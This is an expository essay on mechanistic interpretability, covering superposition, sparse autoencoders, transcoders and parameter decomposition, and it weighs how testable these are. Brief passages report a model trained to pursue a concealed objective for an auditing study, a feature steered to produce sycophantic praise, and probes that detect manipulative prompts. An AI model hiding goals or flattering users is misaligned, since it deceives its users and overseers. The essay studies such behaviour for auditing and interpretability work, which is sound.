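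Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. No transistor is specific to a game. Each does a tiny part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game happened to depend on and another did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of the 385 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

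The experiment located necessary parts correctly but was misleading about their functions, because it relied on inferring what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Wimsatt illustrates this mistake with spark plugs. Testing more behaviours would have helped, since a "Donkey Kong transistor" that also turned out to be necessary for a spreadsheet would not be specific to Donkey Kong. Studying larger units would also have helped, since engineers explain the chip through its registers and arithmetic unit, and few individual transistors have a function worth describing on their own. Circuit researchers who name a head after one task take the same risk. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found includes induction heads, which other researchers had already identified as continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output helps to signal the position of the repeated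 name.

The chip is also an example of a system that can be decomposed even though its tasks share most of the parts they use. Engineers designed it with well-defined parts whose functions people can describe, yet each game depends on at least 1,560 transistors, or 44% of the total, and shares nearly all of them with the other games. So finding that a language model used half of its components for every task would not show that the model cannot be decomposed.

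## Distributed representation and superposition

Single neurons may be the wrong unit for explaining a neural network, just as single transistors were too small a unit for explaining the microprocessor. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activity. GPT-4 may have missed the simple functions of some neurons, but people who inspect vision models also find neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice.

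These results count against the assumption that each neuron has one function. They may also count against decomposition, depending on why the neurons are polysemantic. The usual explanation is that networks use distributed representations, but that term has several meanings.

### Four kinds of representation

The simplest scheme uses one unit for each thing represented. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation, and think it appeals to people because the structure of the hardware then mirrors the structure of the knowledge. InceptionV1's curve detectors come close to this scheme.

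A feature can also be spread over several neurons and still have a direction of its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with strengths f and g:

neuron 1 = f + g
neuron 2 = f − g

Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But half the sum of their activations equals f, and half the difference equals g. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) considers this kind of distribution trivial because it is only a rotated version of a local representation. Studying the neurons one at a time will confuse a researcher, but finding the right two directions avoids this confusion.

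In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. When one feature is active, some others therefore appear slightly active too. This interference is less of a problem in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Finally, a representation may have no separable parts. For example, someone could number 16 coloured shapes at random from 0 to 15 and write each number in binary on four neurons. The whole pattern would identify a red triangle, but no part of it would stand for "red" or "triangle", and the meaning of one neuron's activity would depend on the other three.

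| Representation | Can we assign features to neurons? | Can we assign features to directions? | Can we decompose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features spread over units, no more features than dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superposition | No | Yes, with interference | Yes, if few features are active at once |
| No separable parts | No | No | No |

Neurons look polysemantic in every case except the local one, so finding polysemantic neurons does not show which of the other three cases applies to a network. Decomposition would fail only in the last case.

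Directions can also fail without decomposition failing. An appendix by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describes a code that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, here u and v, into one:

t = (⌊Zu⌋ + v) / Z,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. If Z is 10, u is 0.37 and v is 0.52, then t is 0.352. The first decimal place gives u to one digit, and the rest gives v. The two numbers are separate parts with separate meanings, although they share one dimension and neither has a direction of its own. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely. They think one would pose a fundamental problem only if the network also did complex computation without unpacking the numbers.

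The boundary between superposition and having no parts depends on what counts as a feature. Olah discusses a four-neuron code for 16 coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, and classes it as *maximal* superposition. On his reading, each coloured shape is a feature, and only one of the 16 can occur at a time. This description is legitimate because a later neuron can pick out any one of the shapes. If we write "off" as −1 and "on" as 1, multiplying two patterns neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives 4 if the patterns are the same and at most 2 if they differ, so a threshold of 3 separates one shape from the rest.

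A defender of decomposition can always restore the directions by counting whole activation patterns as features. But a layer of n two-state neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, so the explanation becomes a list of everything the layer can do. A useful decomposition needs far fewer features than patterns, and those features must keep their meanings when they combine.

### What connectionists meant by "distributed"

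Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. They compare the term "distributed" to "moving", because a representation is distributed relative to a choice of concepts, just as an object moves relative to something else. The two-neuron layer is distributed relative to f and g, but local relative to f + g and f − g.

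Timothy van Gelder argued in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", in which the same resources represent several contents. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes his view that this definition covers virtually all the paradigm cases. His definition is broader than the one interpretability researchers use. The two-neuron layer is superposed in van Gelder's sense because both features use both neurons. It is not superposed in Elhage and colleagues' sense, because two features fit into two dimensions. Showing that a network is distributed in van Gelder's sense therefore doesn't count against the view that features are directions.

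A code can also use every unit to represent every object and still be separated exactly into its parts. Suppose a network represents only "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle". A red square next to a blue triangle activates all four features, but so does a blue square next to a red triangle. This is the binding problem. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in which the network multiplies every element of a colour's vector by every element of a shape's vector, then adds up the results for all the objects in the scene. With ten elements in each vector, this takes 100 units, all of which may contribute to both objects. Yet if the shapes' vectors are at right angles and have a length of 1, multiplying the total by the vector for "square" recovers exactly the vector for "red".

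A network might instead give each object an arbitrary label and attach that label to the object's colour and shape. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that such "ID" vectors encode information by reference rather than by value, so they may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs. The network would still have parts, but a researcher who looked for a concept represented by one of these vectors would not find any.

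### Composition competes with superposition

Olah mainly argues that "distributed representation" covers two strategies, compositional and dense codes, which have opposite strengths. A local code for every combination of four colours and four shapes needs 16 neurons. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red triangle by activating two of them. A dense code needs only four.

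The compositional code is easy to decompose and the dense one is not, so these codes do not fall on a single scale from local to distributed. Four on/off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination use all 16, while features that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the same neurons can represent 16 of them. A network can use its patterns to represent combinations of features or to store more features.

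Olah points out that distributed representations trade off generalising to new combinations of features against holding more features than there are neurons, though writers sometimes credit them with both benefits at once. A network that recognises its first purple triangle because it has already learned to recognise purple things and triangles is using composition, which is evidence for decomposition. A network that stores thousands of unrelated facts in a few hundred neurons is more likely to be using superposition.

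Olah also uses the local code to show a weakness of linear probes. A probe could easily learn to detect "red" by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, although the code has no feature for red, only for particular red shapes. So finding a direction that tracks a concept does not show that the concept is one of the network's parts.

The two strategies can be mixed if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. Most combinations of features then never occur, so the network can store more features in the unused patterns. The number of extra features can be studied mathematically, and a very small network is enough to show how this works.

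### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to find out whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network receives a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into m dimensions as Wx, and then tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

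L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Take three equally important features in two dimensions. Let b be zero, and let the three directions have a length of 1 and point 120 degrees apart, like the corners of a triangle seen from its centre. The product of any two different directions is then −0.5, so

```
          1    −0.5  −0.5
WᵀW =   −0.5    1    −0.5
        −0.5  −0.5    1
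```

| Active features (each with value 1) | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because ReLU turns the interference of −0.5 into zero. When two are active, the network recovers each at half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out and it recovers none of them. But if each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active on only about 0.7% of inputs.

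The obvious alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the average value of the third. If each feature is active with probability p and always has the value 1 when active, the expected losses are

triangle: 1.5p² + 1.5p³
dropping a feature: p − p².

At p = 0.05 these come to about 0.004 and 0.048, so the triangle is about twelve times better. The two are equal when p is one third, and above that dropping a feature is better.

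ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, every active feature would leave errors of −0.5 in the other two, and Elhage and colleagues show that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, their networks behaved much as the calculation suggests. A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The transitions between such arrangements were abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes in physics.

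Superposition also makes ablation less reliable, even for a researcher who knows the right directions. Suppose only feature 2 of the triangle is active and she removes the component along feature 1's direction. Feature 1 is irrelevant to this input, so the ablation should change nothing, but it reduces the value read out for feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. She could easily conclude that feature 1 contributes to a task that does not use it.

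### A rescue or a new theory?

A sceptic could say of superposition that researchers assumed each neuron has a single function, found that most do not, and saved decomposition by switching to directions, which are infinitely numerous and much harder to inspect. By Lakatos's standard, such a change to the protective belt is respectable only if it predicts something new.

Sharkey and colleagues trace the idea that representations need not align with single neurons to theoretical work by Hinton in 1981, so the sceptic is wrong that researchers invented directions to explain away polysemantic neurons in modern networks. Researchers also have an independent reason to expect features to be directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. But superposition did become part of the research programme largely to explain polysemantic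 neurons, so their existence cannot also count as a successful prediction.

It does have other consequences:

| Prediction | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A network can store more features than dimensions | Toy models | Yes, and several other groups replicated it |
| Rarer features share dimensions more | Toy models; InceptionV1 | Yes in toy models; InceptionV1 fits, if its later features are rarer |
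| A shared neuron responds to one feature strongly and to others weakly | Toy models | Yes, matching what researchers had already seen in language models |
| Interference makes a network easier to fool with small changes to its input | Toy models | Yes, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed |
| A search for sparse directions recovers the features | Invented data with known features | Yes, almost exactly |
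| Networks that switch on only some of their neurons for each input have less superposition | Not tested by Elhage and colleagues | Open |

The first prediction was risky. Anyone who reasoned from linear models would have expected it to fail, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that if it did, the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". But they had supplied sparse features and trained the network to store as many as possible, so the experiment shows what networks can do under those conditions, not what GPT-2 does. They say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks, and they expect superposition to carry over more readily than the pentagons.

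The evidence from real networks is weaker than it looks, because most of it predates the theory. In InceptionV1, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues suppose this is because later features are rarer, since a floppy ear turns up less often than an edge. In language models, by contrast, the first block of neurons is extremely polysemantic. They suggest that it distinguishes the meanings of a token such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and that each of these meanings is rare. Both explanations are plausible, but the hypothesis fits both patterns only because they inferred the rarity after seeing the patterns. A severe test would require measuring how rare the features are before looking at how they share neurons. Elhage and colleagues list how to estimate sparsity in real models among their open questions.

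The link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) has similar problems. Superposition would explain why such inputs exist and why networks trained to resist them tend to perform worse, but researchers already knew both facts and have other explanations for them.

Searching for sparse directions is the most direct way to apply the hypothesis to real models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) calls this the natural approach for anyone who accepts linear representation and superposition. The method's results in language models need separate examination, partly because it assumes much of what they might seem to confirm.

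### A prediction about Othello

The best example of a risky prediction concerns linear representation rather than superposition. Researchers had trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, the model made moves that were legal on the new board. The model therefore appeared to use a representation of the board that linear probes could not find. This looked like strong evidence against the idea that features are directions.

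Chris Olah argued that the model might be using different features from those the researchers had looked for. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, reached the same conclusion and tested it. He reports in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition* that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this. The model plays both sides, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe for "black" finds no consistent direction. Nanda then edited the model's representation of the board along the new directions, and the model again played legal moves.

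Nanda says the hypothesis had faced "genuine risk of falsification", and he is right that it predicted something the existing evidence seemed to contradict. But the risk was limited, because if "mine" and "opponent's" had failed too, a defender could have proposed another set of features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be. The prediction was respectable because Nanda's features were simple, few and tied to the rules of the game.

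The strong version of the linear hypothesis holds that networks represent *every* feature linearly. Sharkey and colleagues say that some studies have shown it to be false for some models, and that others refuted an early version that required every feature to be one-dimensional. These results rule out treating directions as the universal unit, but they do not refute superposition, which requires only many linear features.

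### What would refute superposition

"Some networks use superposition" is already true of the toy models, and no failure elsewhere could refute it. The claim worth testing is that superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of a particular network. Several findings would count against this:

- Common features share neurons as much as rare ones do, according to an independent measure of how common they are.
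- Two features with overlapping directions occur together, and the network shows no interference. In the triangle, each should look half as strong as it does alone. If a later layer responds to both at full strength, either the network is correcting for the overlap, which a researcher should be able to detect, or the features are stored in some other way.
- A set of directions no larger than the number of dimensions explains the layer's activity, and its effects on later layers, as well as a larger set does. The neurons would then be polysemantic only because the features are rotated.

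Checking whether wider networks have less superposition would not test the hypothesis that superposition results from a shortage of dimensions, because Elhage and colleagues leave open whether it would disappear with scale, stay constant or increase. In their toy models with far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored, so each feature had as little room as before.

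The theory does set a ceiling on how many features a layer can hold. If each feature is active with probability p, accurate recovery of n features requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to

n · p · log(1/p).

If features are active on 0.1% of inputs rather than 5%, the ceiling on the number of recoverable sparse features is about 22 times higher. If a method finds more features than the ceiling allows, they cannot all be recoverable sparse features. But the constant of proportionality is unknown for real networks, so the ceiling is currently too vague to rule out much.

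### More of what, exactly?

Testing for superposition means counting features, and researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions.

If any function of the input counts as a feature, superposition is trivially true. A layer that represents f and g also represents f + g, f − 2g and infinitely many other combinations, so every layer has more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues reject this definition because it makes "cat + car" as fundamental as "cat".

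If features are properties that humans can understand, the number of features in a network depends on what humans understand. A network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on some chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet, and its number of features would rise when somebody recognised it.

They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition still suggests an experiment, in which one trains a larger network and checks whether the meanings of a polysemantic neuron separate. But if the meanings do not separate, a defender can answer that the network was not large enough. Nobody can refute such a claim unless it sets a limit on size, and the same is true of the hypothesis that every behaviour has a small circuit.

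Elhage and colleagues say they are not overly attached to any definition of a feature, and cite a book by Lakatos on how definitions change in the course of research. That is reasonable for a young theory, but it leaves open how much content the theory has. Superposition is literally true in the toy model, where the experimenters chose the features, but real networks come with no list of features. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still find satisfactory formal definitions elusive, and say it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful in practice. They add that even confused concepts can help research progress.

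If superposition is only useful, it is the heuristic of looking for a larger set of sparse directions when neurons make no sense. This heuristic does not need a definition of "feature" that settles every case. But researchers who adopt it for its usefulness can no longer say that a network *has* a million features. They can say only that describing the network with a million directions has worked well for some purpose, and that another method might work better.

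### Computing with overlapping features

So far the toy network has only stored and retrieved features. Real networks also have to calculate with them, which is harder to reconcile with claims about circuits.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The straightforward method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per number, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 numbers. Each neuron was used for a single number when the inputs were dense. With sparse enough inputs, the networks handled more numbers than they had neurons, and many neurons were used for several numbers.

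One trick they found shows how this works. Suppose a neuron serves two inputs, p and q, and computes

h = ReLU(2p − ½q).

The network adds ½h to its answer for |p| and 2h to its answer for |q|. If q is −1 and p is 0, h is ½, so the answer for |q| is 1, which is correct, and the answer for |p| is ¼, a small error. If p is 1 and q is 0, h is 2, so the answer for |p| is correct, but the answer for |q| is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron can correct this by subtracting 5 from the answer for |q| whenever p is 1, which gives −1, and the final ReLU turns that into 0. The size of this correction is invented, but the other weights come from an example that Elhage and colleagues give. The correction fails if p is 1 and q is −1, because the answer for |q| is then 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1, but this seldom happens with sparse inputs.

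The second neuron only corrects for interference caused by the way the network has packed its features. A researcher who removed it would find that the network now outputs a large |q| whenever p is present. She might conclude that the neuron implements a rule, "p rules out q", although the task contains no such rule. Her measurements would be accurate, but she would have repeated the mistake in Wimsatt's spark plug example.

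If a network only stores features in superposition, a researcher who has found the right directions can check each feature by reading it. If the network also computes in superposition, she has to decide which causal effects belong to the algorithm and which are interference. Both are real effects that appear when she patches or ablates. She cannot separate them by ignoring the small ones, because the unwanted 4 in this example is larger than any correct answer.

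Superposition also makes the usual definition of a circuit difficult to apply. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks we observe may be "noisily simulating" much larger and sparser ones. If so, a behaviour may have a small circuit in the larger network, while in the real one the circuit's operations are spread over neurons that also serve hundreds of other circuits. Researchers who search the real network for a small set of neurons may find none, even though the behaviour has a simple explanation. This would again protect localisation from refutation, by placing the circuit in a hypothetical network. To make the claim testable, its defenders must specify how the larger network maps onto the real one and predict the effects of particular interventions, including the errors that should appear when interfering features are active together.

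Narrow sets of prompts can hide the problem. In the toy models, features that tend to occur together usually get directions that are nearly at right angles, so they interfere little. If real networks do the same, a researcher who studies one kind of sentence may see separate parts only because the features that would interfere with them are absent. Her circuit could then pass every test on those prompts and fail on others. Elhage and colleagues conclude that such local analysis is not enough to support claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

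Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have done much less work on how networks compute in superposition than on how they store features in it.

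## Testing decompositions into features and parameter components

If a layer stores sparse features along overlapping directions, researchers must find those directions before they can test claims about them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns many directions from a network's activations without labelled examples of any concept. More recently, some researchers have decomposed the network's weights instead of its activations.

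### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a language model on a large body of text, record the activation vector x at one place in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild x from a few directions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

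Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, and eᵢ, cᵢ and b are other learned quantities. ("Feature" in this context means the vehicle, not the property of the text that it responds to.) Training adjusts all of them to reduce the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each token, and λ balances the two. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

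An SAE's decoder and penalty build in the assumptions that features are directions and that they are sparse, so the SAE cannot directly show that either is false. The only signs of a false assumption would be poor reconstruction of the activations or directions that no one can interpret.

### Early results

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. No single neuron closely matched the Arabic feature, and the nearest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept about 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

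In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which, on average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. The researchers also forced features to be active. When they set a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its normal maximum, the model called a user a genius for inventing "Stop and smell the roses". Without the intervention, it pointed out that the saying was old.

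The bridge feature's response to pictures is good evidence that the feature is more than an artefact of the training text, since nothing in the SAE's training selected for that response. But Templeton and colleagues chose features for detailed analysis partly because those features were easy to interpret. They were persuaded that features and superposition were a useful theory, but wrote that it "still isn't that tested". They had no ground truth to compare the features with, and regarded the loss as only a proxy for interpretability.

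Later tests address four separate claims: that features are single directions, that SAEs find all of them, that a feature's label describes when it is active, and that features are useful units for practical work.

### Circles and magnitudes

The claim that *every* feature is a single direction has clear counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of SAE features that belong together and found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day d lies at

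(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

With the days of the week arranged on a unit circle, adding two days is the same rotation whatever the starting day. Neither coordinate is a feature on its own, because the two do not vary independently. If the first is 1, for example, the second has to be 0. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature of this kind irreducible. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, moved the model's representation to another day's place on the circle, and found that the answers changed to match.

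Defenders of the linear hypothesis can say that features are small subspaces, of which a direction is the simplest kind. Templeton and colleagues had called multidimensional features "quite plausible" in the same month, so this reply was not invented after the fact. It also leads to new tests. Treating the days of the week as a circle, rather than as seven separate directions, implies an order and lets researchers predict the effect of rotating the representation by any amount. Because a whole layer is also a subspace, the reply is informative only if the subspaces stay small.

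Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more radical exception in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. They trained these networks to repeat what they had read. The smallest ones stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, much like the decimal code that packs two numbers into one. In a simplified version with two tokens, let A be +1 and B be −1, and let the state after three tokens be

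h = s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.01s₃.

The sequence ABA gives 0.91. This is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, which is negative, so the second token is B. Adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is A. No search for directions could separate the three tokens, but Csordás and colleagues could still read and change individual tokens by learning the scale of each position.

An obvious objection is that these networks were tiny and unusual. That would be a weak excuse on its own, but it implies that magnitude codes should disappear as networks gain capacity, and the larger recurrent networks did learn linear representations instead. An experiment could settle whether a transformer with too little capacity would use magnitude codes.

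### What the reconstruction leaves out

Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error could be up to √0.35, or 59%, of the typical variation in the activations.

The missing part matters because it does not appear to be just noise. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same size, and found that the SAE errors changed the model's predictions at least twice as much. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a linear map. They also found that larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

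One explanation is that the dictionaries are too small. Templeton and colleagues thought that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with their methods would take far more computing power than training the model had. This may be true, but it is compatible with any amount of error unless it predicts how much there should be. Researchers could make it testable by using small SAEs to forecast how much error a larger one will leave, and on which passages. A bigger dictionary also does not necessarily help, because many of its features may go unused. In the largest SAE, which had 34 million features, about 65% were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million in use.

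### Absorption

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that such labels can have hidden exceptions. In what they call absorption, a feature that seems to respond to words beginning with S may fail to activate on a word such as "short" because a feature for "short" has taken over its role.

This follows from the loss. Let s and w be perpendicular unit vectors for "begins with S" and for the word "short", so that the activation on "short" is s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs "short" with both features at strength 1, so it has a penalty of 2λ. Suppose instead that the encoder of the S feature computes ReLU(s · x − w · x), which is still 1 on other S words but 0 on "short". A second feature along s + w can then reconstruct "short" by itself at strength √2, with a penalty of about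 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct every word perfectly, but the one with the misleading S feature has the lower loss.

Someone who examines only the text on which a feature is active will never see the exception. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the concept was present when the feature was active, but not whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present. A feature for deception with the same kind of exception could be dangerous.

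Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or the sparsity did not get rid of it. Defenders can attribute absorption to the sparsity penalty rather than the network, which would make it the kind of systematic error that Wimsatt expects of any heuristic. If they are right, a different way of training should reduce absorption. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries, in which a small set of features has to reconstruct the activations on its own before the larger sets add detail. Absorption fell considerably, though reconstruction got somewhat worse. This result supports the defence, but the defence also implies that an SAE with a lower loss may have worse features.

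### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features are the network's own units, they should be useful in practical tools. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They concentrated on difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. As a baseline, they tried several standard methods on the raw activations and kept whichever did best on held-out examples. They then added SAE probes to the methods they could choose from. SAE probes did best on some tasks, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

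This design is fairer than comparing one SAE probe with one rival, because almost any method will beat another on a few of 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods without SAEs could find mislabelled data and spurious correlations about as well as the SAEs, which had at first seemed to help with this.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including attempts to trick the model. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap.

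As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring what a model represents. In December 2025 it announced a broader shift from complete reverse engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress.

These results are evidence against the SAEs but hardly any evidence against linear representation, because the method that outperformed the SAEs was a linear probe, which finds a direction in the activations. If the activations contain a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a small set of SAE features does not capture it, the problem is in the dictionary the SAE learned.

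Defenders reply that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, while a probe needs labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues had already made this argument in 2024. They told Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its context. They noticed an unexpected feature for internal conflict among those active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude said that it still knew the word. They also built probes from the few examples they had used to identify features, and most of these probes failed to steer the model.

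Researchers can test the claim about discovery by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to uncover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data. A cleaner test would give the SAE to only half of several teams and keep their other materials the same.

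### Transcoders and what their error terms concede

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder is a similar network that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs. Such a graph shows which features influenced which others in producing one prediction.

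For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which contribute to the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have changed the answer to "Sacramento".

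When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time. To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error node at each layer, which supplies the difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLP's, and fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

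The replacement model would match the original model's output however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence for the graph. The error nodes contribute to the answer but have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace what produced them. Because the attention is fixed, the graph also cannot explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Only interventions on the original model, like the one with California, could show that the explanation is wrong. The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

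Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also found that transcoders did much worse when their inputs differed from those they were trained on. They replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model with transcoders, and gave each transcoder either the clean input its layer would get in the original model or an input containing the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of a layer should work on both. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 on clean inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 on inputs with errors. Those trained on inputs with errors did well on such inputs, but raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean ones.

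The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original layers do not do. Bushnaq and colleagues had trained them to match the model's final output, whereas researchers usually train transcoders to match each layer's output, so the result does not apply directly to Anthropic's graphs. But it is a good example of a severe test, because the problem did not show up in the condition the transcoders were trained for.

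### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues think the trouble comes from replacing part of a network with something of a different form. Parameter decomposition instead keeps the network's own arithmetic and divides its weights into parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire. They used it to decompose the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back.

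VPD writes each matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the input points along v and writes that amount along u. Δ is whatever remains. The number of terms can exceed the number of dimensions, which allows for superposition. The parts have to meet four requirements:

- *Parameter faithfulness.* The parts add up to the original weights. Including Δ guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small.
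- *Minimality.* As few parts as possible should matter on any input. A separate network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 to 1, and training penalises high values.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness.* Any selection of parts that includes the important ones should produce the same output.
- *Simplicity.* Each subcomponent has a single direction to read from and a single direction to write to. A further penalty, roughly n · log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that matters n times, favours splitting up parts that do two unrelated jobs. One that matters 8 times costs 25.4, while two that matter 4 times each cost 18.6 together.

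The third requirement matters most. A weaker version would require only that removing all the unimportant parts *together* leaves the output unchanged. Suppose part A raises a logit by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both matter under the stricter test.

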